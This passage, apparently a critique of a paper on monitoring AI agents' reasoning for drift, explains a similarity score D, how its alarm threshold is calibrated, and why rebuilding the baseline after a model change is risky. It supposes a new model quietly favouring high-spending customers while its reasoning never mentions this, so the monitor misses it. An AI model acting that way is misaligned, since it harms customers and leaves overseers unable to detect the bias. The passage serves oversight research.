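D is zero when the two averages point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. In the paper's simulation, the alarm threshold for the riskiest agents was about 0.02, or an angle of about 11 degrees. A new model that makes the same decisions but explains them in a different style could easily push D above that threshold.

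The threshold also depends on the number of runs. For the riskiest agents, the proposal compares at least 500 approved runs with the latest 100. In the simulation, setting the threshold by comparing two halves of the 500 caused false alarms for about 90% of unchanged agents in this group, instead of the intended 5%. This happened because an average over 100 runs varies more than one over 250. Setting the threshold from simulated samples of 500 and 100 runs fixed this.

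The paper proposes rebuilding the baseline, including setting a new threshold, after a model change, but the only test of the monitor used artificial lists of numbers, with no language model or real reasoning. The paper also warns that a stable D does not prove that the reasoning is correct or that the hidden computation is unchanged.

Rebuilding the baseline also risks treating a new bias as normal. If the new model has started to favour customers who spend more, the monitor will never flag its reasoning. The proposal requires people to review at least 10% of the approved reasoning, but they would miss the bias if the text doesn't mention spending. The shop should therefore run the counterfactual tests on the new model's actions first, and use its reasoning as a baseline only if the results are acceptable.
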